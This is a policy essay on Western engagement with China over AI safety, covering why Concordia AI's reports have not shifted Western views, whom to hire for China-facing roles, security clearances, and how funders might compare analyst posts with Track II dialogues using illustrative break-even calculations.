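Beijing-based Concordia AI already publishes in English much of what another analyst would find in Chinese sources. Its 107-slide *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months, and identified 11 groups responsible for a large share of them. Concordia published a new edition in July 2026, and its newsletter had reached its 31st regular brief by the end of that October. If Western views were wrong mainly because this information wasn't available in English, those views should have started to change.

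Many people have used the reports. In a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) cited the latest edition's finding that monthly output of Chinese papers on advanced AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia among its contributors. Kimmel relied on Concordia's count of unofficial dialogues.

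The reports were meant to correct the belief that China doesn't care about AI risks or is unlikely to act on them, but that belief seems to have survived. In May 2024, Ng said on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that influential voices were arguing for it. More than a year later, Brian Tse wrote in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that this reasoning still "pervades U.S. policy and tech circles". Tse runs Concordia, so he has a reason to say that the problem remains unsolved. But the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* had a similar impression at a conference in Berkeley, where even technical staff at leading AI companies assumed that China would never slow down. Thorbecke found in September 2026 that most people still thought cooperation with Beijing on the risks of advanced AI was impossible.

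These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have surveyed policymakers before and after they read the reports. The belief may have weakened among specialists while remaining common elsewhere. Beijing's own behaviour also changed over the period, which makes the reports' effect hard to isolate. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, described safety as a rising priority for Beijing, though still linked to geopolitical competition. A Western official who changed their mind after 2024 may have been responding to what China was doing rather than to the reports.

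There is even less evidence of an effect on policy. The 2024 report can't have caused the first official AI talks, because its summary lists China's decision to pursue them as a finding. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Trump and Xi authorised talks in May 2026 because American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent, who went on to lead the talks, had warned that AI could help someone attack American banks on a large scale. That danger explains Washington's interest better than a survey of Chinese research does. The reports may still have helped officials who wanted talks answer colleagues who said that China didn't care. A memo or an official's own account could show this, but neither has come to light.

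The belief lasts partly because it is useful. *Transformer* describes how a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 by warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Someone who uses China as an argument against regulation won't drop that argument because of a better translation. *Transformer* has a stake in the wider debate, since its main funder also supports AI safety work, but it quotes the campaign directly.

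Some readers also distrust those who report on China's safety commitments. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project disputes the view of Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers in a safety pledge by Chinese companies. It argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI limit what those companies can do, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. In another article, China Media Project describes Concordia as a well-connected group that amplifies China's promises, and calls for comparing those promises with what China does. That is a fair request, but Concordia also publishes unflattering results, such as its finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety evaluations alongside a release in the past year.

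An analyst whom a Western official already trusts might therefore succeed where Concordia has not. But that analyst would run into a disagreement that Chinese documents can't easily settle. Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He could accept every number in Concordia's reports and still think so, because the reports mostly count papers, standards and evaluations, and his claim is about what the Chinese government would do in a negotiation.

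### When the work gets used

Another analyst is most likely to change something when a particular official has to make a decision by a known date and hasn't made up their mind. The decision also has to depend on something in the Chinese sources. For example, before the next round of talks, Bessent's staff will have to decide which AI incidents the two governments should report to each other. An analyst could tell them how the Chinese framework grades risks, which terms differ from the American ones, and which Chinese body would have to approve a change. Bessent's small staff may not have anyone else to ask. They would need to already know the analyst or someone the analyst works for.

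Analysis written for no particular reader usually goes unread. ChinaTalk says that many think-tank reports get fewer than 50 downloads, and that its own posts, which go to 50,000 free subscribers, each draw fewer than a dozen substantive replies. In its view, newsletters are better than reports at reaching the young staff who draft laws. It says it hopes its writing on export controls influenced policy, but offers no proof. A report with 50 readers can still have influence if one of them is the official who matters, but an analyst who can't name that official before starting is relying on luck to reach them.

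Even a well-targeted report can fail if the official has already decided, as Biden had by the time CSET finished counting Chinese chip orders. It can also fail if the official's superiors have forbidden talks, or if the official finds the mistaken belief convenient. In those cases, adding another analyst would probably not help.

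## Choosing whom to hire

An employer can avoid much wasted work by naming the decision the new hire should influence before advertising the post. The employer can then identify which step towards that decision is failing and write the job requirements to find someone who can fix it.

Suppose a Western institute that tests AI models wants TC260, the Chinese standards group, to add a test to its framework for AI agents. If the institute learns of drafts only after the comment period has closed, it needs someone who reads Chinese standards every week. If it reads the drafts in time but the drafters ignore its letters, another reader won't help, and it should look for someone the drafters would agree to meet. If the drafters reply politely but change nothing, an engineer they respect may be more persuasive. A job advertisement that says "Mandarin and a strong network preferred" would attract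 the same applicants in all three cases.

Employers can test each requirement by asking whether a candidate without it would fail at the named step, and whether a colleague, an interpreter or software could cover the gap.

### Five posts

| Post | Step it should improve | Chinese | What software or an interpreter can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source analyst | Reading | Advanced reading essential for a team's only reader; speaking useful | Searching, skimming and first drafts, but not the final check |
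| Dialogue organiser | Getting a meeting | Useful; working Chinese essential if no colleague or partner has it | Interpreting at sessions, routine letters |
| Technical expert for talks | Being believed | Unnecessary | Nearly everything, if the interpreter knows the technical terms |
| Senior former official | Reaching people with a mandate | Unnecessary; conversation useful | Nearly everything except private talk |
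| Bilingual programme manager | Links between the other steps | Professional reading, writing and speech essential | Routine drafts only |

Most employers want a source analyst to read Chinese, but they disagree about how well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Research Associate, China Strategy Initiative* requires full professional proficiency. RAND asked for advanced reading from junior China analysts and warned applicants that it might test them. IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, from early 2026, asks less of its China-watching researcher, suggesting level 4 (roughly intermediate) or above on the HSK, China's official test for foreign learners. IAPS expects even strong candidates to have a somewhat limited understanding of policy documents without a dictionary or machine translation. That seems reasonable on a team where someone else can catch mistakes,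 but risky if the analyst is the organisation's only reader of Chinese.

CSET's *Research Analysts*, a job notice that closed in July 2026, doesn't ask for Chinese language skills, although the analysts may cover Chinese work on advanced AI. It asks for experience with data and familiarity with a statistical language such as Python or R. CSET can hire analysts who don't read Chinese because it already pays professional translators.

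A dialogue organiser often has to handle logistics and also persuade Chinese institutes to take part and help them get permission. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings senior scientists from several countries together in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, did not ask for Chinese when it advertised for an events associate with a January 2026 deadline. That suits the logistics part of the work, which includes arranging translation, venues and catering, but not the work with Chinese institutes. Harvard's Belfer Center lists Mandarin proficiency as a basic qualification for a researcher who also helps run its China Working Group. For its Fellow position, the Safe AI Forum asks for strong familiarity with China or experience there, but does not specify the language.

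A technical expert doesn't need to speak Chinese, because an interpreter can translate a discussion of model testing. The interpreter needs the glossary and slides beforehand, and the agenda has to allow extra time. Some experts also know the Chinese field from working in it. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* describes Yawen Duan, who led work on a risk management framework for advanced AI at Concordia AI and now studies risk thresholds and red lines at the Safe AI Forum. Few people have both technical expertise and that experience, so an employer who requires both may wait a long time.

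The nearest match for a senior former official is a senior China post for which RAND (2023) called Mandarin "preferred, but not obligatory". It wanted substantial experience with the US government or policymakers and at least an interim Secret clearance. For talks with China, an employer should also check whether the candidate's contacts are current, for example by asking which Chinese counterparts have met the candidate in the past year and what those counterparts said that wasn't already public. Many former officials could do this work in a few days a month.

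The bilingual programme manager keeps the other four informed. The closest match to this post is CSIS's *Program Coordinator & Research Assistant OR Program Manager & Research Associate* (2026), which involves analysing Chinese documents and handling email about events in Chinese, as well as managing budgets, contracts and travel. Software can draft the emails, but the manager has to notice when a polite reply is a refusal. At Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng manages work with the United Nations and Track II dialogues while also publishing research (Oxford Martin AIGI, *Kwan Yee Ng*).

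An organisation can hire different people for different strengths. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* has two co-directors with a China focus. Matt Sheehan specialises in China's AI ecosystem, and Scott Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts.

### What employers seem to find scarce

Employers often require Chinese for junior posts but treat it as optional for senior ones. IAPS requires it of the China-watching researcher but calls it "not essential" for the manager who leads the team and its outreach to governments. At RAND, the junior analyst had to read Chinese, while the senior post had stricter requirements for government experience and clearance. Employers apparently think senior staff can rely on colleagues for Chinese but need standing of their own.

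A job can require a skill that isn't scarce. An employer can insist on Chinese at a modest salary only if enough applicants know it, and CSIS offers $57,000 to $67,000 for its bilingual post. The Safe AI Forum offers about $69,000 to $96,000 for an events associate who doesn't need Chinese, though its pay varies by location and the two employers may have different budgets.

Pay comparisons within one employer are fairer. IAPS has the same salary bands for researchers who read Chinese sources and for those who work on general strategy. The Carnegie Endowment's James C. Gaither Junior Fellows Program pays every fellow $4,000 a month, whether they join the Asia Program, where Chinese reading is essential, or the technology programme, which asks only for strong writing and research. Equal pay is consistent with a surplus of junior applicants who read Chinese, though fixed pay scales are weak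 evidence either way.

One job notice suggests that some combinations of qualifications are hard to find. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research Assistant/Policy Analyst, Security and Foreign Affairs* (2026) requires professional Chinese and eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, but waives the language requirement, though not the clearance requirement, for applicants with exceptional qualifications in other areas.

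The IAPS, CSIS, CSET and Safe AI Forum notices don't require existing contacts among Chinese officials. This is more likely because organisations approach well-connected people privately than because employers care less about access, as supporters of the language view could argue. Job notices are therefore better evidence of how organisations choose analysts and coordinators than of how they choose former ambassadors. Some of these notices are two or three years old, and translation software has improved since.

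### Clearance and citizenship

Most posts in this field don't require a security clearance. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of roles at the American think tanks it recommends to need one. The trade-off between having contacts in China and getting a clearance therefore mostly affects later career options, including a move into government, where the work may have more influence.

The American clearance form asks about close or continuing contact over the past seven years with foreigners to whom the applicant is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation" (quoted in ClearanceJobs, *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed*, 2019). A good dialogue organiser has to build relationships that fit this description. The guideline on foreign influence also covers business, financial and property interests, according to *Understanding Guideline B*.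 The guidelines apply to every executive agency that decides on clearances, as the Energy Department noted in the Federal Register (2017), so an applicant can't avoid them by choosing a more lenient agency.

It is unclear how often time in China leads to a refusal. The PIE News reports that Rosie Levine, who directs the US-China Education Trust, sees no "clear evidence" that it hurts applicants' chances. But the Trust mentions longer waits for people who have studied there. The Trust reports that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and recruited a few, so investigators have some reason to ask about time spent there.

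The kind of experience probably matters too. 80,000 Hours expects people who worked for foreign media in China to face fewer problems than those who worked for organisations affiliated with the Chinese government. A year at a state-backed institute in Beijing may therefore be better for access but worse for a clearance than a year at a foreign newspaper. An employer who needs both can have one person keep up the contacts and another hold the clearance. Anyone who may want a government job later should keep a dated record of foreign contacts and funding.

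Citizenship matters most for posts that work closely with the Chinese government, and 80,000 Hours counts AI governance research at Chinese universities and think tanks among them. It considers citizenship usually unimportant for coordination between China and the West, and thinks having several nationalities on a team is often an advantage. Concordia AI required professional-level Mandarin reading and listening for its Singapore post *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, but only preferred Singaporean citizenship or permanent residence.

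Chinese citizens can face obstacles to employment in both China and the United States. More than six months of study abroad may disqualify them from some public-sector jobs in China, such as police posts. In the United States, people with close ties to China may face extra scrutiny even in jobs that need no clearance. A Western employer who rejects all such candidates would lose many of the best readers of Chinese. But an employer who wants them to brief officials in Washington should first find out whether those officials will accept briefings from them.

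### Training someone instead

80,000 Hours estimates that learning Chinese takes around 18 months of full-time study, close to the State Department's estimate of 88 weeks. 80,000 Hours also says that gaining a general understanding of the language and culture probably takes at least a year in China.

Paying a mid-level researcher for 88 weeks would cost about $120,000 before tuition, at $71,000 a year, the bottom of IAPS's pay band. NBR's *Chinese Language Fellowship Program (2026-2027)* gives an idea of what one year of study costs. It offers American doctoral students up to $50,000 for nine months of intensive Chinese in Taiwan or China, followed by a summer of further classes. A beginner would complete little more than half of the 88 weeks in that time.

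This expense is hard to justify for a source analyst when graduates who already read Chinese are looking for work. Training makes more sense for someone with a rarer asset and a long career ahead, such as a young engineer whose work Chinese researchers already cite. The engineer could become useful before finishing the 88 weeks because, judging by IAPS's standard, intermediate reading and good software are enough for some tasks. An established scientist who attends two meetings a year should hire an interpreter.

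80,000 Hours also suggests that after one or two years a learner should have the beginnings of a network, near-fluency or a similarly impressive achievement, a fairly stable job that keeps teaching them about the country, and knowledge of a global problem. An employer could check for these before paying for another year.

### Two candidates for two posts

Suppose an organisation has to choose between someone who reads Chinese fluently but has no contacts in China and a respected AI scientist who knows no Chinese. The table uses invented chances of success at each step, which multiply as in the earlier examples.

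| Post | Step | Fluent reader | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source analyst | Find and interpret the right documents | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| | Judge their technical importance | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| | Get a Western official to use the answer | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Overall | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Technical expert for talks | Prepare from documents the organiser supplies | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| | Get Chinese scientists to take part | 0.3 | 0.8 |
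| | Persuade them on a technical point | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| | Overall | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The reader is the better source analyst and the scientist is the better expert for talks, but the first result is less certain. If software and a few hours of a freelance reader's time raised the scientist's chance of finding and interpreting the right documents from 0.3 to 0.45, the two candidates would be about equal as analysts. In talks, the reader lacks standing, so even perfect preparation would raise the reader's overall chance of success only from 0.08 to 0.09.

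The example also suggests hiring both on different terms. If the reader's briefing raised the scientist's preparation from 0.6 to 0.9, the scientist's chance in the talks would rise from 0.34 to 0.50. That gain is about twice what the reader could achieve alone in the talks. The reader's work fills a year, while the scientist may be needed for only ten days, so an organisation with money for one salary might employ the reader and pay the scientist a fee.

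These scores can't show which post matters more, because a better-informed official and a persuaded Chinese scientist are different results. An employer has to decide on the more important post before comparing candidates. It also helps to have two people score the candidates separately, because someone who already has a favourite can easily pick scores that support that choice.

### Spotting a wrong hire

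A work test can prevent some hiring mistakes. IAPS tests whether candidates for its China-watching post can read Chinese policy documents. The Carnegie Endowment has replaced the set essay in its junior fellows application with a writing sample, because language models can now produce a high-quality essay. Candidates could also use a language model to complete a translation exercise at home. An employer could instead give them a Chinese regulation with a machine translation that omits a sentence and gets one legal term wrong, then ask in a live interview which parts of the translation an official could safely rely on.

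After the hire, the clearest warning sign is that the analyst keeps writing reports that nobody requested and nobody asks questions about. This may be the employer's fault for never giving the analyst a particular reader to write for. A useful check is to have the analyst answer three questions from one official's staff and see whether the staff ask another.

For an organiser, the equivalent is a list of meetings that led to no second meeting, shared draft or further messages. As with refused meetings, the employer should check whether the same institutions are still meeting other foreigners before blaming the organiser.

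A former official's contacts may be out of date if each trip produces only what Chinese state media have already published. The employer can test this by writing down the published Chinese position before the trip and comparing it with the official's notes. It is a bad sign if Chinese scientists applaud a technical expert's talk but never ask how a test works. If a bilingual programme manager spends most of the week interpreting and booking hotels, the employer should hire an interpreter or an events assistant and give the manager time to read.

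## Choosing what to fund

Grants for engagement with China mostly pay for one of five things: translation and monitoring of Chinese sources, analyst posts, Track II dialogues, exchanges and fellowships, or technical safety research in China. Public records show what some of these cost, but the records are incomplete. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) doesn't publish some of its AI safety grants.

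### What funders have paid for

Translation and monitoring are cheap. Grant lists rarely show them separately, but a journalism grant gives an idea of the price. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists a $100,000 grant to the Tarbell Center in its *2025 Impact Report*, for one fellow's salary for a year and about 14 stories on AI. A bilingual writer who follows Chinese AI policy might cost about the same.

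The Ford Foundation has funded analysts at two institutions. It gave a Stanford research centre $485,000 over two years to encourage better-informed policy on advanced technology in China, and gave Brookings $1.2 million over four years for work on China policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Its recommended funding for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group, rose from $10,000 in 2022 to nearly $1.4 million in 2026, plus up to $206,000 if the lab raises money elsewhere.

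Dialogues have the clearest prices. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* estimates that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including the venue and briefings before and after. Founders Pledge's own grants include $100,000 for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and €115,000 for a US–China session on AI and biological risks. In 2025 it also gave $140,000 to plan possible talks on artificial general intelligence and $50,000 for Brookings and the Hoover Institution to brief American officials. Smaller projects can cost less. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists an $80,000 grant from October 2026 for scenario discussions with a Shanghai institute on how conflict in space could lead to nuclear war, and for an American-Russian exercise.

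The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has received about $2.7 million in publicly disclosed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.08 million in 2024. Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient Giving advises, lists two grants totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026.

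The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute also paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, though Brookings doesn't give the amounts. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, says in *‘No Harm to Citizens’* that the talks "would not be possible" without Minderoo. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* says a $200,000 grant revived the only bilateral US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues when it was close to collapse for lack of money. Grantees thanking a donor and donors raising money both have reasons to exaggerate. Still, a dialogue can stop if it loses its main funder, so rescuing one may have a large counterfactual effect.

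Funders can also pay for more comfortable meetings. Founders Pledge suggests that business-class flights, good hotels and long dinners may attract senior people and help them speak frankly. Participants obviously stand to benefit from this advice, but it fits what members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue said about their dinners. It is harder to get a minister's attention with money. An American agency spent about $5 million on the older nuclear dialogue, and Beijing still refused official talks.

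Exchanges and fellowships vary most in how soon they could have an effect. Founders Pledge paid $150,000 for one government placement on AI and biosecurity, which puts a specialist close to decisions immediately. MATS describes a fellowship in which researchers working with the Safe AI Forum may study how Chinese and Western institutions could align their safety tests. A year of study in China might take a decade to have any influence.

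Publicly listed grants for technical safety research in China are hard to find. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, which goes back to 2019, includes no university or laboratory in mainland China. The nearest recipient is the Singapore AI Safety Hub, with $474,000 in 2026 and up to $496,000 more in matching funds.

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Grant | Delay before results | What money can buy | What it can't buy |
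|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and monitoring | Days to weeks | Reliable texts, alerts, a second reader | A reader who has a decision to make |
| Analyst posts | Months to two years | Research time, databases, travel | An official's trust |
| Track II dialogues | Several years for a new one | Venues, preparation, briefings | A mandate or a minister's attention |
| Exchanges and fellowships | Up to 15 years, less for placements | Language, experience, early contacts | A security clearance or a later job |
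| Technical research in China | One to three years | Salaries, computing power, papers | Official approval or use by companies |

The estimate for dialogues comes from Brookings and Tsinghua, whose teams met nine times over more than four years before official AI talks began. A funder who can promise only one year should therefore look for an existing dialogue to support.

### An example with $1 million a year

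Suppose a funder has $1 million a year and is choosing between analysts and dialogues. An analyst might cost $150,000 a year, the price of the government placement and about twice the lowest salary at IAPS. The budget would then pay for six analysts and leave $100,000 for translation and databases. If a dialogue session costs $200,000, the middle of the Founders Pledge range, the same budget would pay for five sessions.

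The effects have to be assumed. Say each analyst gives four briefings a year to officials who still have a decision to make, and each briefing has a 1% chance of changing the decision. The six analysts would change

6 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.24 decisions a year,

or about one every four years. Five sessions would do equally well if each had a 4.8% chance of changing a decision, since 5 × 0.048 is also 0.24. This is the break-even chance. If a decision changed by a dialogue is worth v times as much as one changed by a briefing, the break-even chance is 4.8% divided by v.

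| Assumption changed | Break-even chance per session |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| A session costs $100,000 | 2.4% |
| A session costs $300,000 | 7.2% |
| An analyst costs $250,000 | 3.2% |
| Each analyst gives one useful briefing a year | 1.2% |
| A briefing has a 0.1% chance of changing a decision | 0.48% |
| A briefing has a 5% chance of changing a decision | 24% |
| A decision changed by a dialogue is worth ten times as much | 0.48% |

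The answer depends mostly on how often a briefing changes a decision and how much more a decision reached through dialogue is worth. The break-even chance varies by a factor of fifty across plausible guesses about briefings, but only by a factor of three across the published range of session costs. A funder would therefore gain more from better estimates of how briefings affect decisions than from negotiating session costs.

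There is a little evidence about dialogues to compare with the 4.8%. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020, Chinese officials who feared an American attack used unofficial talks to send warnings. The warnings reached the leaders of the US Defense Department, who called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This is one person's account, and the department might have learned of the fear in another way, but this is the kind of result a funder hopes for.

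Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts philanthropic funding for unofficial diplomacy involving the United States at $1–4 million a year. At $200,000 a session, $2.5 million a year would pay for about 125 sessions over ten years. If one of those sessions changed a decision, the success rate would be 0.8%. If Brookings and Tsinghua also deserve credit for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, that would make two changed decisions and a rate of 1.6%. For dialogues to match the analysts, a decision changed by a dialogue would have to be worth three to six times as much as one changed by a briefing. That seems possible when the decision concerns nuclear weapons or a feared attack.

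This check is crude because it leaves out quiet successes, which would raise the rate, and government-funded sessions, which would lower it. It also doesn't test whether 1% is right for briefings, and there are too few documented cases to estimate that.

Delay makes a new dialogue less attractive. If the sessions in the first two years of a five-year grant only help people get to know each other, each later session needs an 8% chance of success for the grant to break even. The delay matters even more to someone who expects the crucial decisions about AI to come within three years.

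The funder may be able to support both dialogue and analysts. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met about twice a year, and two sessions would cost $400,000. The remaining $600,000 would pay for four analysts to prepare the American participants and brief officials afterwards. Because each step of engagement multiplies the effect of the others, this could achieve more than either grant alone. It would probably also work better than paying one team to meet five times a year, which would leave its members little time for research between sessions.

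### Harms and safeguards

Chinese officials may see a Western grant as an attempt to influence their country. Founders Pledge gives this as one reason to be wary of directly funding policy organisations in China, along with legal restrictions, poor knowledge of Chinese policymaking and the risk of subsidising sensitive technology. It would ideally use money from neutral countries with no stake in the outcome, or from several funders together. Neutral money is hard to find. Minderoo, for example, is from Australia, an American ally. Even a dialogue can make AI safety look like a foreign idea. Founders Pledge advises visitors to ask what their hosts think of a problem instead of telling them what to do.

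Western officials can also suspect a dialogue of serving the other side. During the Cold War, Soviet and East German intelligence services put money and agents into Western peace movements. A Reagan administration official described people at Pugwash, which brought together scientists from both blocs, as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". A dialogue that publishes the names of its funders is easier to defend in both capitals, even if its discussions stay private.

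Talks can also leak information about what AI systems can do. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems from revealing how capable a country's systems already are. A participant might reveal capabilities on purpose to build trust, or by accident while discussing which research a company is funding. It is unclear whether such disclosures make a race more or less intense. In one formal model they cite, disclosure increases the danger, but in a later one it does so only when a small lead gives a large advantage.

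A carefully chosen agenda is the best safeguard. Guest and Williams recommend topics such as risk assessment before a model's release, lessons from national regulation and red lines that no developer should cross. Among technical subjects, they prefer methods that do little to make models more useful, such as detecting when a system behaves unusually. A funder can request the agenda and ask a technical expert who isn't attending to check it.

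Some participants will be gathering intelligence. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's security ministry and elsewhere. Founders Pledge sees an advantage in this because reports from the meeting reach the government quickly, but participants may also spread false claims. It advises organisers to warn participants beforehand, debrief them afterwards and say in any report which claims lack evidence.

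Several funders may compete for the same few Chinese scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua as a signatory of its statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and any new organiser would like to invite him too. Some Chinese institutions reportedly let their experts meet the same foreigner only twice a year, and every trip uses up goodwill with the office that approves it. Founders Pledge describes coordination between dialogues as "ad-hoc and highly limited" and doesn't know how many dialogues are too many.

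Anyone seeking funding for a new dialogue should name the Chinese participants they plan to invite and find out which other dialogues those people attend. If most already attend two or three, the money would do more good supporting one of those dialogues, or a dialogue that brings in Chinese participants who write technical standards and rarely meet foreigners.

A careless project by one person or a small group can do damage that lasts after the project ends. If someone emails twenty Chinese laboratories to propose a halt to AI development, a university could respond by forbidding its staff to reply to the next group, even if that group is better prepared. Badly run unofficial talks can also interfere with official ones. The Logan Act, an American law from 1799, makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Founders Pledge advises organisers to keep their governments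 informed. A small funder can also ask two people with long experience of China to review a plan, and give them the power to stop it.

### Paying Chinese researchers

In 2023, the LessWrong writer who complained that expatriates filled China's AI safety forums guessed that hiring ten graduates in Shanghai to do technical alignment work would build the field faster than hiring ten expatriates in Beijing to promote it. The writer's colleagues found AI risk interesting and might have changed jobs for good pay, but people around them thought working for a cause was naive. A salary of $50,000 to $100,000, high for someone with a doctorate in the field, would make the work respectable. Ten such salaries would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year.

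The recent rise in Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers gives some support to the view that jobs do more than speeches to build a field. Much of the work came from universities and laboratories, where people earn salaries and build careers by publishing.

But the writer also expected that the field would barely exist in five more years if nothing changed. It grew much sooner, apparently without large Western grants to Chinese laboratories, although unpublished grants make this hard to confirm. Official interest probably helped, as did better models, which made safety a practical problem for Chinese companies. A Western funder who pays ten salaries today may be funding work that a Chinese university would have paid for anyway. The same money would probably have made much more difference in 2023, when the writer knew of a single technical alignment group whose founder paid for everything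 himself.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value. High pay attracts people who would work on anything, and some research on controlling models makes the models more useful to their developers. Foreign salaries for Chinese AI researchers could alarm the Chinese and US governments. Beijing now restricts some AI experts' travel, and Washington might see the funding as help for a rival. A funder would need legal advice in both countries before paying anyone.

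The writer was probably right that local researchers earn more respect than foreign organisers. This is a good reason for Western groups to seek out Chinese scientists whose work others already use, but a weaker reason to pay their salaries. The best remaining case for a grant is research on a neglected subject, such as detecting models that deceive their testers, where a Chinese institution will share the cost and publish the results. Joint projects in which each side pays its own researchers carry less risk. A workshop or shared test in Singapore might also help, if the Chinese participants can get permission to travel.

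### Tests to set in advance

A funder should write down what would count as success before paying, because almost any grantee can later cite a good meeting or a widely read report. The deadlines and thresholds below are suggestions.

| Grant | Sign of success | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and monitoring | Two named offices use the texts within six months | Software gives the same readers an adequate text sooner |
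| Analyst posts | A named official's staff ask for work before a decision | No such request after 18 months |
| Track II dialogues | The same core group returns, the Chinese side brings its own drafts, and both teams brief officials | After four sessions, participants still only repeat published positions |
| Exchanges and fellowships | After two years, more fellows than rejected finalists work on China and AI | No difference between the two groups |
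| Technical research in China | Outside researchers or a Chinese developer use the method | The host would have paid, or the work mainly improves capabilities |

Comparing fellows with rejected finalists gives a rough estimate of the fellowship's counterfactual effect, because both groups were ambitious enough to apply and good enough to be considered. If the selectors chose well, the comparison overstates the effect, because the fellows would have done better even without the fellowship. For the other grants, a funder can ask applicants what they will do if they are turned down. An applicant who would carry on with another donor's money needs the grant less than one who would stop.

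Matching funds are another way to test whether anyone else values a project. Part of the Oxford China Policy Lab's 2026 support, for example, depends on its finding other donors. Matching suits a dialogue less well if raising the money means publicising meetings whose members want to keep a low profile.

Dialogues also need several years of support, which makes it harder to hold them to account. Founders Pledge treats this as an open question. One solution is to promise three years of funding with a review after 18 months, and to tell the organiser at the start what would end the grant. The reviewer should speak to participants separately and ask what they learned that wasn't already public. The reviewer should also ask officials whether they remember the briefings the organiser claims to have given them.

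A crisis between the two governments is a poor reason to end a dialogue, since the warnings in 2020 came at a time of high tension. A lack of official talks is also a poor reason, unless the grantee promised them. But a funder should pause a project at once if taking part endangers a Chinese colleague or if someone has disclosed sensitive technical details. When a grant hasn't worked, several months' notice gives the organiser time to introduce the Chinese participants to another group.
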